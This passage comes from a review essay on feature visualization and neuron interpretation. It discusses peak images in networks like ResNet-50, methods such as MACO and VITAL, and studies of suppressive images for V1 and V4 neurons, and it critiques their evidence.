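The score, averaged over classes, stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that peak images do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a good peak image might differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But they argue that a good image of a cat should resemble cat photographs in the middle layers, where units respond to more complex patterns and parts of objects.

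This doesn't necessarily make the final image misleading. In a network like this one, the cat unit's response depends only on the activity in the layer just before it, so the unit responds equally to two images that evoke the same activity there, even if their activity in earlier layers differs. A line drawing of a cat lacks the colour and texture of a photograph, so it would probably evoke quite different activity in the early layers, but it would still be a good illustration of what the cat unit responds to.

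The scale also makes scores hard to compare across layers. Suppose that in an early layer, photographs of different classes correlate at 0.30 and photographs of the same class at 0.32. A peak image that correlates with cat photographs at 0.30 scores 0, and one that correlates at 0.31 scores 0.5, although they are almost equally similar to the photographs. If the figures in a middle layer are 0.30 and 0.60, a score of 0 means that the peak image is much less similar to cat photographs than they are to each other. The low scores in the middle layers are therefore better evidence for Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion than the low scores in the early layers.

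A peak image would be misleading if it activated the cat unit in a different way than photographs of cats do. Correlations over a whole layer can't settle whether it does, because only a few of the layer's units may matter to the cat unit. Nor can high scores in late layers, as the researchers point out, since similar activity can arise in different ways. A more direct test would be to silence the middle-layer units that contribute most to the cat unit's response to photographs. If the response to the peak image hardly fell, the image must be activating the cat unit in some other way.

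### Keeping peak images close to photographs

A natural remedy is to make the search produce images that share more properties with photographs. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves of light and dark, from very broad to very fine. Each wave has a magnitude r, its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Ordinary searches on large modern networks put far too much strength into the fine waves. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large collection of photographs and searches only over the phases.

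To test whether the peak images for output units were recognisable, Fel and colleagues gave them to six other networks. Depending on the networks involved, these classified between 48 and 97 percent of MACO's images correctly, compared with 20 to 64 percent of images made with Olah and colleagues' method. The gains were much smaller on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, which fell from 250 to 231 for one network and from 318 to 313 for another.

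They also repeated the task with covered copies, using 174 people and the output units of three networks. People who saw MACO's images did significantly better than people who saw images from the older method, who did not do significantly better than people who saw no reference images. No group saw photographs, so the experiment can't show whether MACO's images are as useful as this simplest alternative.

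Fixing the magnitudes doesn't guarantee that the result looks like a photograph, because an image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like cloudy noise. The constraint is also too strict for some units. MACO can't produce a picture of perfectly even stripes, because such a picture concentrates its strength in a few waves, even if that is what the unit responds to most.

More realistic images also produced weaker activation. MACO normally crops the image at random and adds noise during the search. When Fel and colleagues left out both steps, the unit's response rose from about 5 to 12, but the images became less like photographs, and their score on the distance measure rose from 208 to 325. They acknowledge that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well, and that exposing a misleading feature may require an image that departs from natural statistics.

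Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, went further and stopped maximising the response. Their method uses reference photographs, which are random photographs of the class for an output unit, and the crops that activate the unit most for a unit inside the network. The network's layers consist of channels, each of which looks for one pattern at every position. For each channel in a few chosen layers, the method sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest, both for the image it is generating and for the photographs. It then changes the generated image until the sorted lists match.

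Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in a typical photograph. An ordinary search might repeat the same pattern across the image, producing a 5 at every position. VITAL would penalise that image because three of its four values are too high. Because VITAL sorts the values before comparing them, the pattern can appear at any of the four positions. For units inside the network, VITAL weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit's response, so if a unit responds only to a bird's beak, the grass behind the bird should have little effect on the image.

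VITAL's images are much more recognisable than MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, identified the right class for 66.6 percent of the images VITAL made for ResNet-50's output units, compared with 12.9 percent for MACO's images and 69.1 percent for real photographs. On four other networks, VITAL scored between 56 and 68 percent and MACO between 4 and 18. In a study with 58 people, participants rated how well the images matched a word, rated how well they matched a set of photographs, and described some of them in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. Görgün and colleagues report that it also came first in another study that used the protocol of the MACO experiment.

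Most of these tests give an image a higher score for looking like its class, whether or not it shows what the unit uses. A realistic cow on grass would score well with both CLIP and the human raters even if the unit responded only to the grass. VITAL's weighting is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the estimated contributions being right. VITAL also builds its images from the statistics of photographs, so it is unlikely to reveal features those photographs lack. Finding such features was one of the main reasons for synthesising images.

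The measures of realism also don't always agree. For ResNet-50, an older method called DeepInversion produced images closer to photographs than VITAL's on the distance measure (36 against 59), but CLIP recognised only 30 percent of them. Researchers could test whether VITAL's realism makes its images more faithful by showing some people the images and others the photographs used to make them, then asking both groups to predict responses to new photographs. If the second group did just as well, the synthetic images would have added nothing beyond the photographs.

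### Testing a description on new images

Two methods from 2026 start from a unit's top-ranked photographs and make new pictures to find out which properties of the photographs matter. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) take the 20 photographs that activate a unit most, crop them to the region responsible and group similar crops together. They use CLIP to choose two phrases for each group from a fixed list. Like Lad and colleagues, they then generate pictures from each phrase with a text-to-image model and count how many activate the unit more strongly than 99 percent of photographs do.

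For one unit, the top photographs suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Pictures produced from the first phrase passed the threshold 98 percent of the time, but those from the second did so only 26 percent of the time. The photographs alone would not have revealed this difference.

For units near the end of ResNet-50, the average pass rate was 86.3 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for the best rival method. About 13 points of this 28-point lead arise because Ji and colleagues discard every phrase that scores below the initial average and then average the rest. If three phrases score 90, 80 and 30 percent, their average is 67. Dropping the worst raises it to 85, although the other two phrases are no better. Without this step, the method scored 72.9 percent. Testing the remaining phrases on a fresh set of pictures would give a fairer figure.

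Discarding bad descriptions is still useful, and 72.9 percent is well above the rival's score. But the method also leaves out units without a clear preference, which probably raises its score. A more basic limitation, shared by Lad and colleagues' test, is that the pictures may contain more than the phrase mentions. If a unit responded to every kind of dog, the method would still accept "curly dense coat" as its description, because most pictures of curly coats would show dogs. Testing the unit on pictures of smooth-haired dogs would reveal the mistake.

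Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change the network's activity directly and look at the picture that results. They study the features found by a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites the activity of a vision network as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one image. Each number is the activation of one feature and can be treated as a unit. If h is the original activity at some patch of the image, a is the feature's activation there and w is the direction in which the feature changes the activity, the altered activity is

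h′ = h + (γ − 1) · a · w.

Setting γ above 1 strengthens the feature, and setting it below 1 weakens it. A decoder then converts the altered activity back into a picture. In one example, the top photographs showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature might also have concerned the tail's position or whether the bird was flying. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which favours the colour explanation.

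To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave them to an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and asked which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. They used five pairs of photographs for each of 1,000 features, pairing photographs that were similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. The results below are for features from the vision network DINOv3, on two collections of bird photographs, one of cars and one of general images. Guessing would again score 50 percent.

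| Evidence given to the model | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | General (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top photographs and altered pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top photographs and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

In seven of eight comparisons across two vision networks, the altered pictures improved accuracy over the two kinds of photograph together, by at most 1.8 points. They lowered accuracy on general images with DINOv3. Weakly activating photographs were more useful in every comparison, and they need no intervention or decoder.

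The altered pictures may have helped so little because the method doesn't control the features very precisely. For features of this kind, the response changed in the intended direction only 64 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, a picture meant to show more of a feature could mislead anyone who relied on it. The decoder may also add details, much as a generator does in a search. Better control might therefore produce larger gains. None of the conditions included a synthetic peak image, so the experiment didn't test whether adding one to the photographs would have helped.

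## What weaker and suppressed responses add to the peak

In Gu and colleagues' experiment, photographs that only weakly activated a feature made predictions more accurate in every comparison. A weak response from a living neuron can be even more informative. Many neurons fire steadily while the animal looks at a blank grey screen. An image can therefore lower their firing below this baseline as well as raise it, but a search for the peak is not designed to find the images that lower it.

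### Sparse and non-sparse neurons

The recordings in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cover 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two monkeys for each area. Each session included between 7,500 and 15,000 different pictures. The researchers built a digital twin of each neuron and kept the twins whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses to test pictures. This left 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, so the V4 results exclude nearly half the recorded neurons, the ones the twins predicted worst.

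The team then ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin and measured how lopsided the predicted responses were. Their measure, skewness, is the average over all pictures of

((r − r̄) / s)³,

where r is the response to one picture, r̄ is the average response and s is the standard deviation. If responses spread equally far above and below the average, the skewness is 0. For a neuron that fires at one fixed rate for a tenth of all pictures and is silent for the rest, it is 2.7. If the neuron fires for only one picture in a hundred, it is 9.8.

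The researchers called neurons *sparse* if their skewness was above 2 and *non-sparse* if it was below 2. They chose 2 because it is the skewness of an exponential distribution, in which weak responses are common and stronger ones become steadily rarer. The cut-off is only a convenience, since there was no gap between the two groups. 315 of the V1 neurons and 168 of the V4 neurons were non-sparse. Neurons that fired more during the grey screen also tended to be less sparse.

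A peak image can describe a sparse neuron fairly well. If a neuron is nearly silent at rest and fires only for a concave curve, its peak image shows the curve, and almost any picture without one evokes almost no response.

Now imagine a neuron that fires 20 spikes per second at rest, with the response

r = 20 + 40m − 15l.

Here m is how strongly a picture contains the curve, from 0 to 1, and l is how strongly it contains a grid. The peak image has the curve and no grid, and evokes 60 spikes per second. For pictures without the curve, the rate ranges from 20 down to 5, depending on the grid. The peak image doesn't show that the grid suppresses the neuron, and a neuron suppressed by red fur instead could have the same peak.

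Low skewness alone doesn't show that a neuron has a second feature that suppresses it. A neuron that fires at one rate above its baseline for half of all pictures and stays at its baseline for the other half has a skewness of 0, though nothing suppresses it. To check for suppression, researchers have to look at the pictures that draw the weakest responses and compare those responses with the baseline.

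### The least activating images

The dual-feature team found these pictures by selecting the photographs with the lowest predicted responses and by running the usual search in reverse to lower the twin's response. They gave all the images the same overall contrast within the receptive field, because faint pictures might otherwise have filled the bottom of the ranking. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully equalise the effective contrast for a nonlinear neuron, so contrast may still explain some of the suppression.

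In V1, the most activating images showed edges and stripes, as expected. The least activating images also had clear patterns, but these differed from the most activating ones in orientation, stripe width, phase or texture. Physiologists already knew that stripes at right angles to a V1 neuron's preferred orientation can suppress it, but the differences in these images were more varied. In V4, the least activating images had different contours, colour combinations and textures from the most activating ones.

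To see whether textbook neurons would give the same result, the researchers simulated a simple cell and a complex cell and ranked 200,000 pictures for each. The simple cell's least activating pictures had its preferred orientation but a different phase, while the complex cell's had nothing obvious in common. The recorded V1 neurons matched neither pattern, which rules out the two idealised models. A picture in the wrong phase could suppress the simulated simple cell, but neither model included separate inhibition from other neurons, such as the kind that crossed stripes reveal. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model with such inhibition would fit.

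The team also tested whether the least activating pictures for a neuron resemble one another. They measured similarity with DreamSim, a network tuned to match people's judgements of how alike two pictures look. For each non-sparse neuron, they compared the ten least activating pictures with one another and with random pictures, and did the same for the ten most activating. In V4, the pictures within each set were significantly more alike than chance for all 168 neurons. In V1, this was true of the most activating pictures for 293 of 315 neurons and of the least activating pictures for 281.

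So the bottom of the range was about as orderly as the top. However, the *Dual-feature selectivity* preprint explains that the test used computer-made scenes, each with one simple textured object in front of a textured background. The whole set had only 47 categories of texture, so ten pictures can easily share one, which made this an easier test than photographs would have been.

Next, the researchers scored each picture by its similarity to a V4 neuron's most and least activating pictures, and used the two scores to predict the neuron's response to it. For non-sparse neurons, the scores explained 23 percent of the variation in responses on average, compared with 4 percent when random pictures replaced both sets. Replacing only the least activating pictures also made the predictions worse. For sparse neurons, the scores explained 13 percent, and the least activating pictures contributed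 almost nothing.

The low end of the response range therefore adds information about non-sparse neurons. But the researchers go too far in concluding that the two features approximate V4 responses well. The responses came from the twins and contained no trial noise, so noise can't account for the missing 77 percent. Some of the shortfall may come from DreamSim, because images it rates as similar needn't evoke similar responses in a neuron.

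The team saw no consistent relationship between the features that excite a neuron and those that suppress it, but they may have missed one because still pictures don't show motion. *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages* (2025) reports that the exciting and suppressing features of V4 neurons tend to move in opposite directions.

### Which findings come from recordings

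Most of these results are the twins' predictions. *Dual-feature selectivity* tested such predictions directly with the pictures that the monkeys saw repeatedly, 75 for the V1 twins and 150 for the V4 twins. For each neuron, the researchers checked where the pictures with the highest and lowest predicted responses ranked in the recorded responses. For non-sparse neurons, both predictions were good, and the weakest picture reduced firing below the baseline. For sparse neurons, the twins predicted the strongest picture reliably, but the picture they predicted to be weakest could rank anywhere.

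The twins fail here because a sparse neuron fires so little at rest that its rate has little room to fall. Suppose a sparse V1 neuron fires once per second at rest. The team counted V1 spikes over 120 milliseconds, so 50 showings of a picture that has no effect would produce about six spikes, and a picture that silences the neuron would produce none. For a neuron that drops from 20 spikes per second to 5, the totals would be 120 and 30. The animals also saw each training picture only once, so a sparse neuron's twin had almost no data from which to learn what suppresses the neuron.

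Sparse neurons may still have suppressive features, because suppression is nearly invisible when there is little firing to reduce. An experimenter could look for it by showing a suspected suppressor together with the neuron's preferred pattern, as experiments with crossed stripes in V1 do.

The researchers also checked the extreme images with a second set of twins. The second V1 twins had the same architecture but different starting weights, while the second V4 twins had a different architecture and were trained from scratch. Compared with 200,000 other pictures, the most activating images still ranked near the top and the least activating near the bottom, so the images are unlikely to reflect a quirk of one network. But both sets of twins learned from the same recordings and would share any errors in them.

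The monkeys never saw the extreme images themselves. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) tested such images in V4 of two other monkeys. They used a model of each neuron to predict its responses to 500,000 photographs and picked those with the highest and lowest predictions, usually ten of each. In the next session, they showed these photographs along with about 750 random ones. The typical neuron responded more strongly to the top photographs than to 98.5 percent of the random ones, and more strongly to the bottom photographs than to only 5.5 percent.

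The bottom photographs also reduced firing below its rate during a blank screen, so they suppressed the neurons rather than merely failing to excite them. The blank screen came immediately after the photograph, however, so a rebound in firing could have exaggerated the difference. The dual-feature team avoided this problem by measuring the baseline before the first picture. Gondur and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their electrodes may have picked up several neurons at once, but the dual-feature team found suppression in single neurons. Together, the two studies make a strong case that ordinary photographs can suppress V4 neurons.

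Photographs may be better than synthetic images for finding what suppresses a neuron. In the same recordings, synthetic images made to drive neurons hard worked about as well as the photographs that drew the strongest responses, but synthetic images made to suppress neurons worked less well than the photographs that drew the weakest.

### Predicting responses from both ends

To test whether knowing the low end of a neuron's response range helps predict its responses to new photographs, Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate their V4 models, giving each network a different selection of photographs. With fewer than 5,000 photographs, a mixture from the top and bottom of the range worked better than a random selection, while photographs from the top alone or the bottom alone worked worse. With larger training sets, random photographs worked better than the mixture, so the two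 extremes are an efficient sample when photographs are few but can't replace the middle of the range.

They also asked people to choose which of two images would evoke the larger response from a V4 model, and told them after each choice whether they were right. People who had first seen images from both ends of the response range did best. Those who had seen only the top images did about as well as those who had seen none. For units in ResNet-50, the top images alone helped as much as images from both ends.

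People with no reference images could learn from the feedback, so the V4 result is weaker evidence against peak images than it would otherwise be. The experiment also covered only ten V4 models and ten artificial units. Still, there is a good reason for the two kinds of unit to differ. Networks like ResNet-50 replace every negative value with zero, so the bottom of a unit's range is flat, as it is for a sparse neuron. The median skewness was 0.87 for V4 neurons, 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50 and 4.43 for units in a late layer. Evidence that peak images help people understand late artificial units may therefore not carry over to V4.

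Weakly activating images can be useful even where nothing suppresses the unit. The small networks learned to imitate ResNet-50 units better from the most and least activating images together than from the most activating images alone. Gondur and colleagues explain this with the example of a unit that detects dogs. A network trained only on images of dogs may learn the small differences in response between breeds without learning that the unit does not respond to cats and aeroplanes.

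### Features that seem to change with activation

In artificial networks, the middle of the activation range can suggest a different feature from the top. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example, using pictures generated to activate one feature of the vision network DINOv3 to increasing degrees. At lower activations, the pictures showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, and often no ball. At the highest activations, they all contained a prominent tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the highest-activation pictures would probably call this a ball feature.

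Something similar happens with text. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to examine a network that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which eight are active for any word or piece of a word. One feature responded most strongly to phrases that were all about nuclear weapons. It responded more weakly to troops going to Afghanistan and Iraq, a threat from Pakistan and plans for an attack, so its subject seemed to be international conflict in general. Another feature responded most to the Space Shuttle, and more weakly to space probes, *Star Trek* and a sentence in which someone "shuttled" away from something.

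These examples may have different explanations. A tennis court may be weak evidence for the same thing that a ball indicates strongly, in which case "tennis" would describe the whole range. Nuclear weapons could be an extreme case of international conflict. But "shuttled" seems to share only its spelling with the spacecraft. A unit may also respond to unrelated things, and *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) notes that looking further down the ranking may reveal more of them.

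### Weighting images instead of cutting them off

The usual way to include more than the peak is to set a threshold and look at every image that drives the neuron above it. For a neuron that responds strongly to tennis balls and weakly to tennis courts, a high threshold selects only balls. Lowering it makes the selection mostly courts, because images that barely pass are usually far more common than images that pass easily.

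*A Distributional View* proposes drawing images at random with a probability that rises with their activation:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x)).

For an image x, s(x) is the feature's activation, p(x) is the image's natural frequency, and q(x) is the probability of drawing it after the weighting. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how strongly activation affects the draw. At β = 0 it has no effect, and as β grows the draw concentrates on the images that activate the feature most.

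Suppose 1 percent of all images are close-ups of tennis balls with an activation of 4, and 9 percent are courts with an activation of 2. The remaining 90 percent have an activation of 0. At β = 1, the weights are 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.546 for balls, 0.09 × e² = 0.665 for courts and 0.9 for everything else. Dividing each by their total of 2.111 gives the middle row below.

| β | Tennis balls | Tennis courts | Everything else |
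|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |

At β = 1, both balls and courts are common enough to notice. With a threshold of 3 we would see only balls, and with a threshold of 1 we would see nine courts for every ball.

The exponential form comes from requiring the new distribution, q, to stay as close to p as possible. Of all distributions with a given average activation, it has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. In a two-dimensional toy example, the researchers set the two methods to the same average activation and measured how far each departed from p, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest of three activation levels, the threshold method scored 0.62 and the exponential weighting scored 0.51.

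The method has that advantage by definition, because it picks whatever stays closest to p. The advantage doesn't show that the images give people a more accurate idea of the feature. A single value of β also mixes all the levels, so someone would have to compare several values to notice the shift from courts to balls. The researchers use only values of zero or more. For a non-sparse neuron, a negative β would favour the images that suppress it, so the same formula could cover both ends of the neuron's range of responses.

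The choice of p strongly affects the sample. If the images came from a sports archive with 49 percent courts, 1 percent balls and 50 percent other pictures, the draw at β = 1 would contain 77.6 percent courts and 11.7 percent balls. The sample would then suggest a court feature, even though the feature and β are the same as before.

Nobody knows p for natural images, so the researchers use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and push each step towards higher activation. When they replaced their general model with one trained only on faces, picture-quality scores fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They accept that an explanation depends on the chosen p. The tennis pictures also came from this process, so the generator may have contributed to the shift. Ranking real photographs by activation and looking at several bands of activation would be a useful check.

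In a blind test with 100 features, four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept. The average was 2.92 for this method and 1.92 for MACO, but nobody tested whether the concepts the raters saw predicted the feature's activation.

### Whether weak activations are only noise

One objection is that the lower part of the range isn't worth describing. Kerrigan and colleagues take this view of the features in their classifier, citing earlier work in which low activations tended to be noisier and less important than high ones.

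Interference is a plausible mechanism for this. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, in which case their directions can't all be at right angles. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1 between them, a strength of 10 along one registers as 1 along the other. A weak activation might therefore be a by-product of an unrelated feature.

The simplest version of this objection fails for non-sparse neurons. Gondur and colleagues used models to choose the suppressive photographs before the recording session that tested them, and chance variation would not have produced low responses again. Repetition can't settle the matter for artificial units, because their responses usually don't vary between trials.

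Testing a description on new examples would help, but interference can be systematic enough that a description of it would still pass. For the classifier, a better test would be to set the conflict feature to zero wherever its activation is below 2, leave stronger activations unchanged, and run the articles again. If the predicted categories and their probabilities hardly changed, the classifier would not depend on the weak activations. Kerrigan and colleagues show how each feature's activation relates to the predictions, but they point out that this is only a correlation.

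For units like the tennis feature, it would also help to know where the activation comes from. For each input, Bağcı and colleagues multiply the activity of each unit in the previous layer by the weight of its connection, which gives a list of contributions to the response. They then group inputs with similar lists, assuming that different concepts reach a unit through different earlier units. They do this for a unit's strongest activations, but the same method could be applied to weaker ones. If courts and balls had similar lists, a single graded feature would be the likely explanation. Two distinct groups would suggest two features that share a unit, and courts whose lists had little in common would look more like interference.

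How much weak responses matter in the brain depends on whether later areas use them. The dual-feature researchers argue that a neuron that can fire above and below its baseline may carry more information. A noiseless neuron that fires for one picture in a hundred and is otherwise silent conveys 0.08 bits per picture, while one with three equally common firing rates conveys 1.58 bits. The gain is smaller if the exciting or suppressing features are rare, and the extra firing uses energy.

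They also found that pictures that suppress one neuron often strongly excite or suppress others, even in a different monkey, as one might expect if suppression carried useful information. But this result comes from digital twins, and all the V4 twins used the same ResNet-50 features, which alone could make the neurons seem to share preferences.

Gondur and colleagues measured the value of the low end more directly by training a network to recognise objects from the responses of their V4 models, then removing everything below a threshold from each response. The network then needed 2.5 times as many models to reach the same accuracy. A ratio of around two would be expected if both ends were equally useful, because it takes two one-sided signals to replace one two-sided signal. For ResNet-50 units, measured before the network removes negative values, the ratio was only 1.6. The weaker V4 responses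 therefore contain information about objects that a trained network can use. No one has tested whether the inferotemporal cortex uses this information, which would require recording there while suppressing chosen V4 neurons with these photographs.
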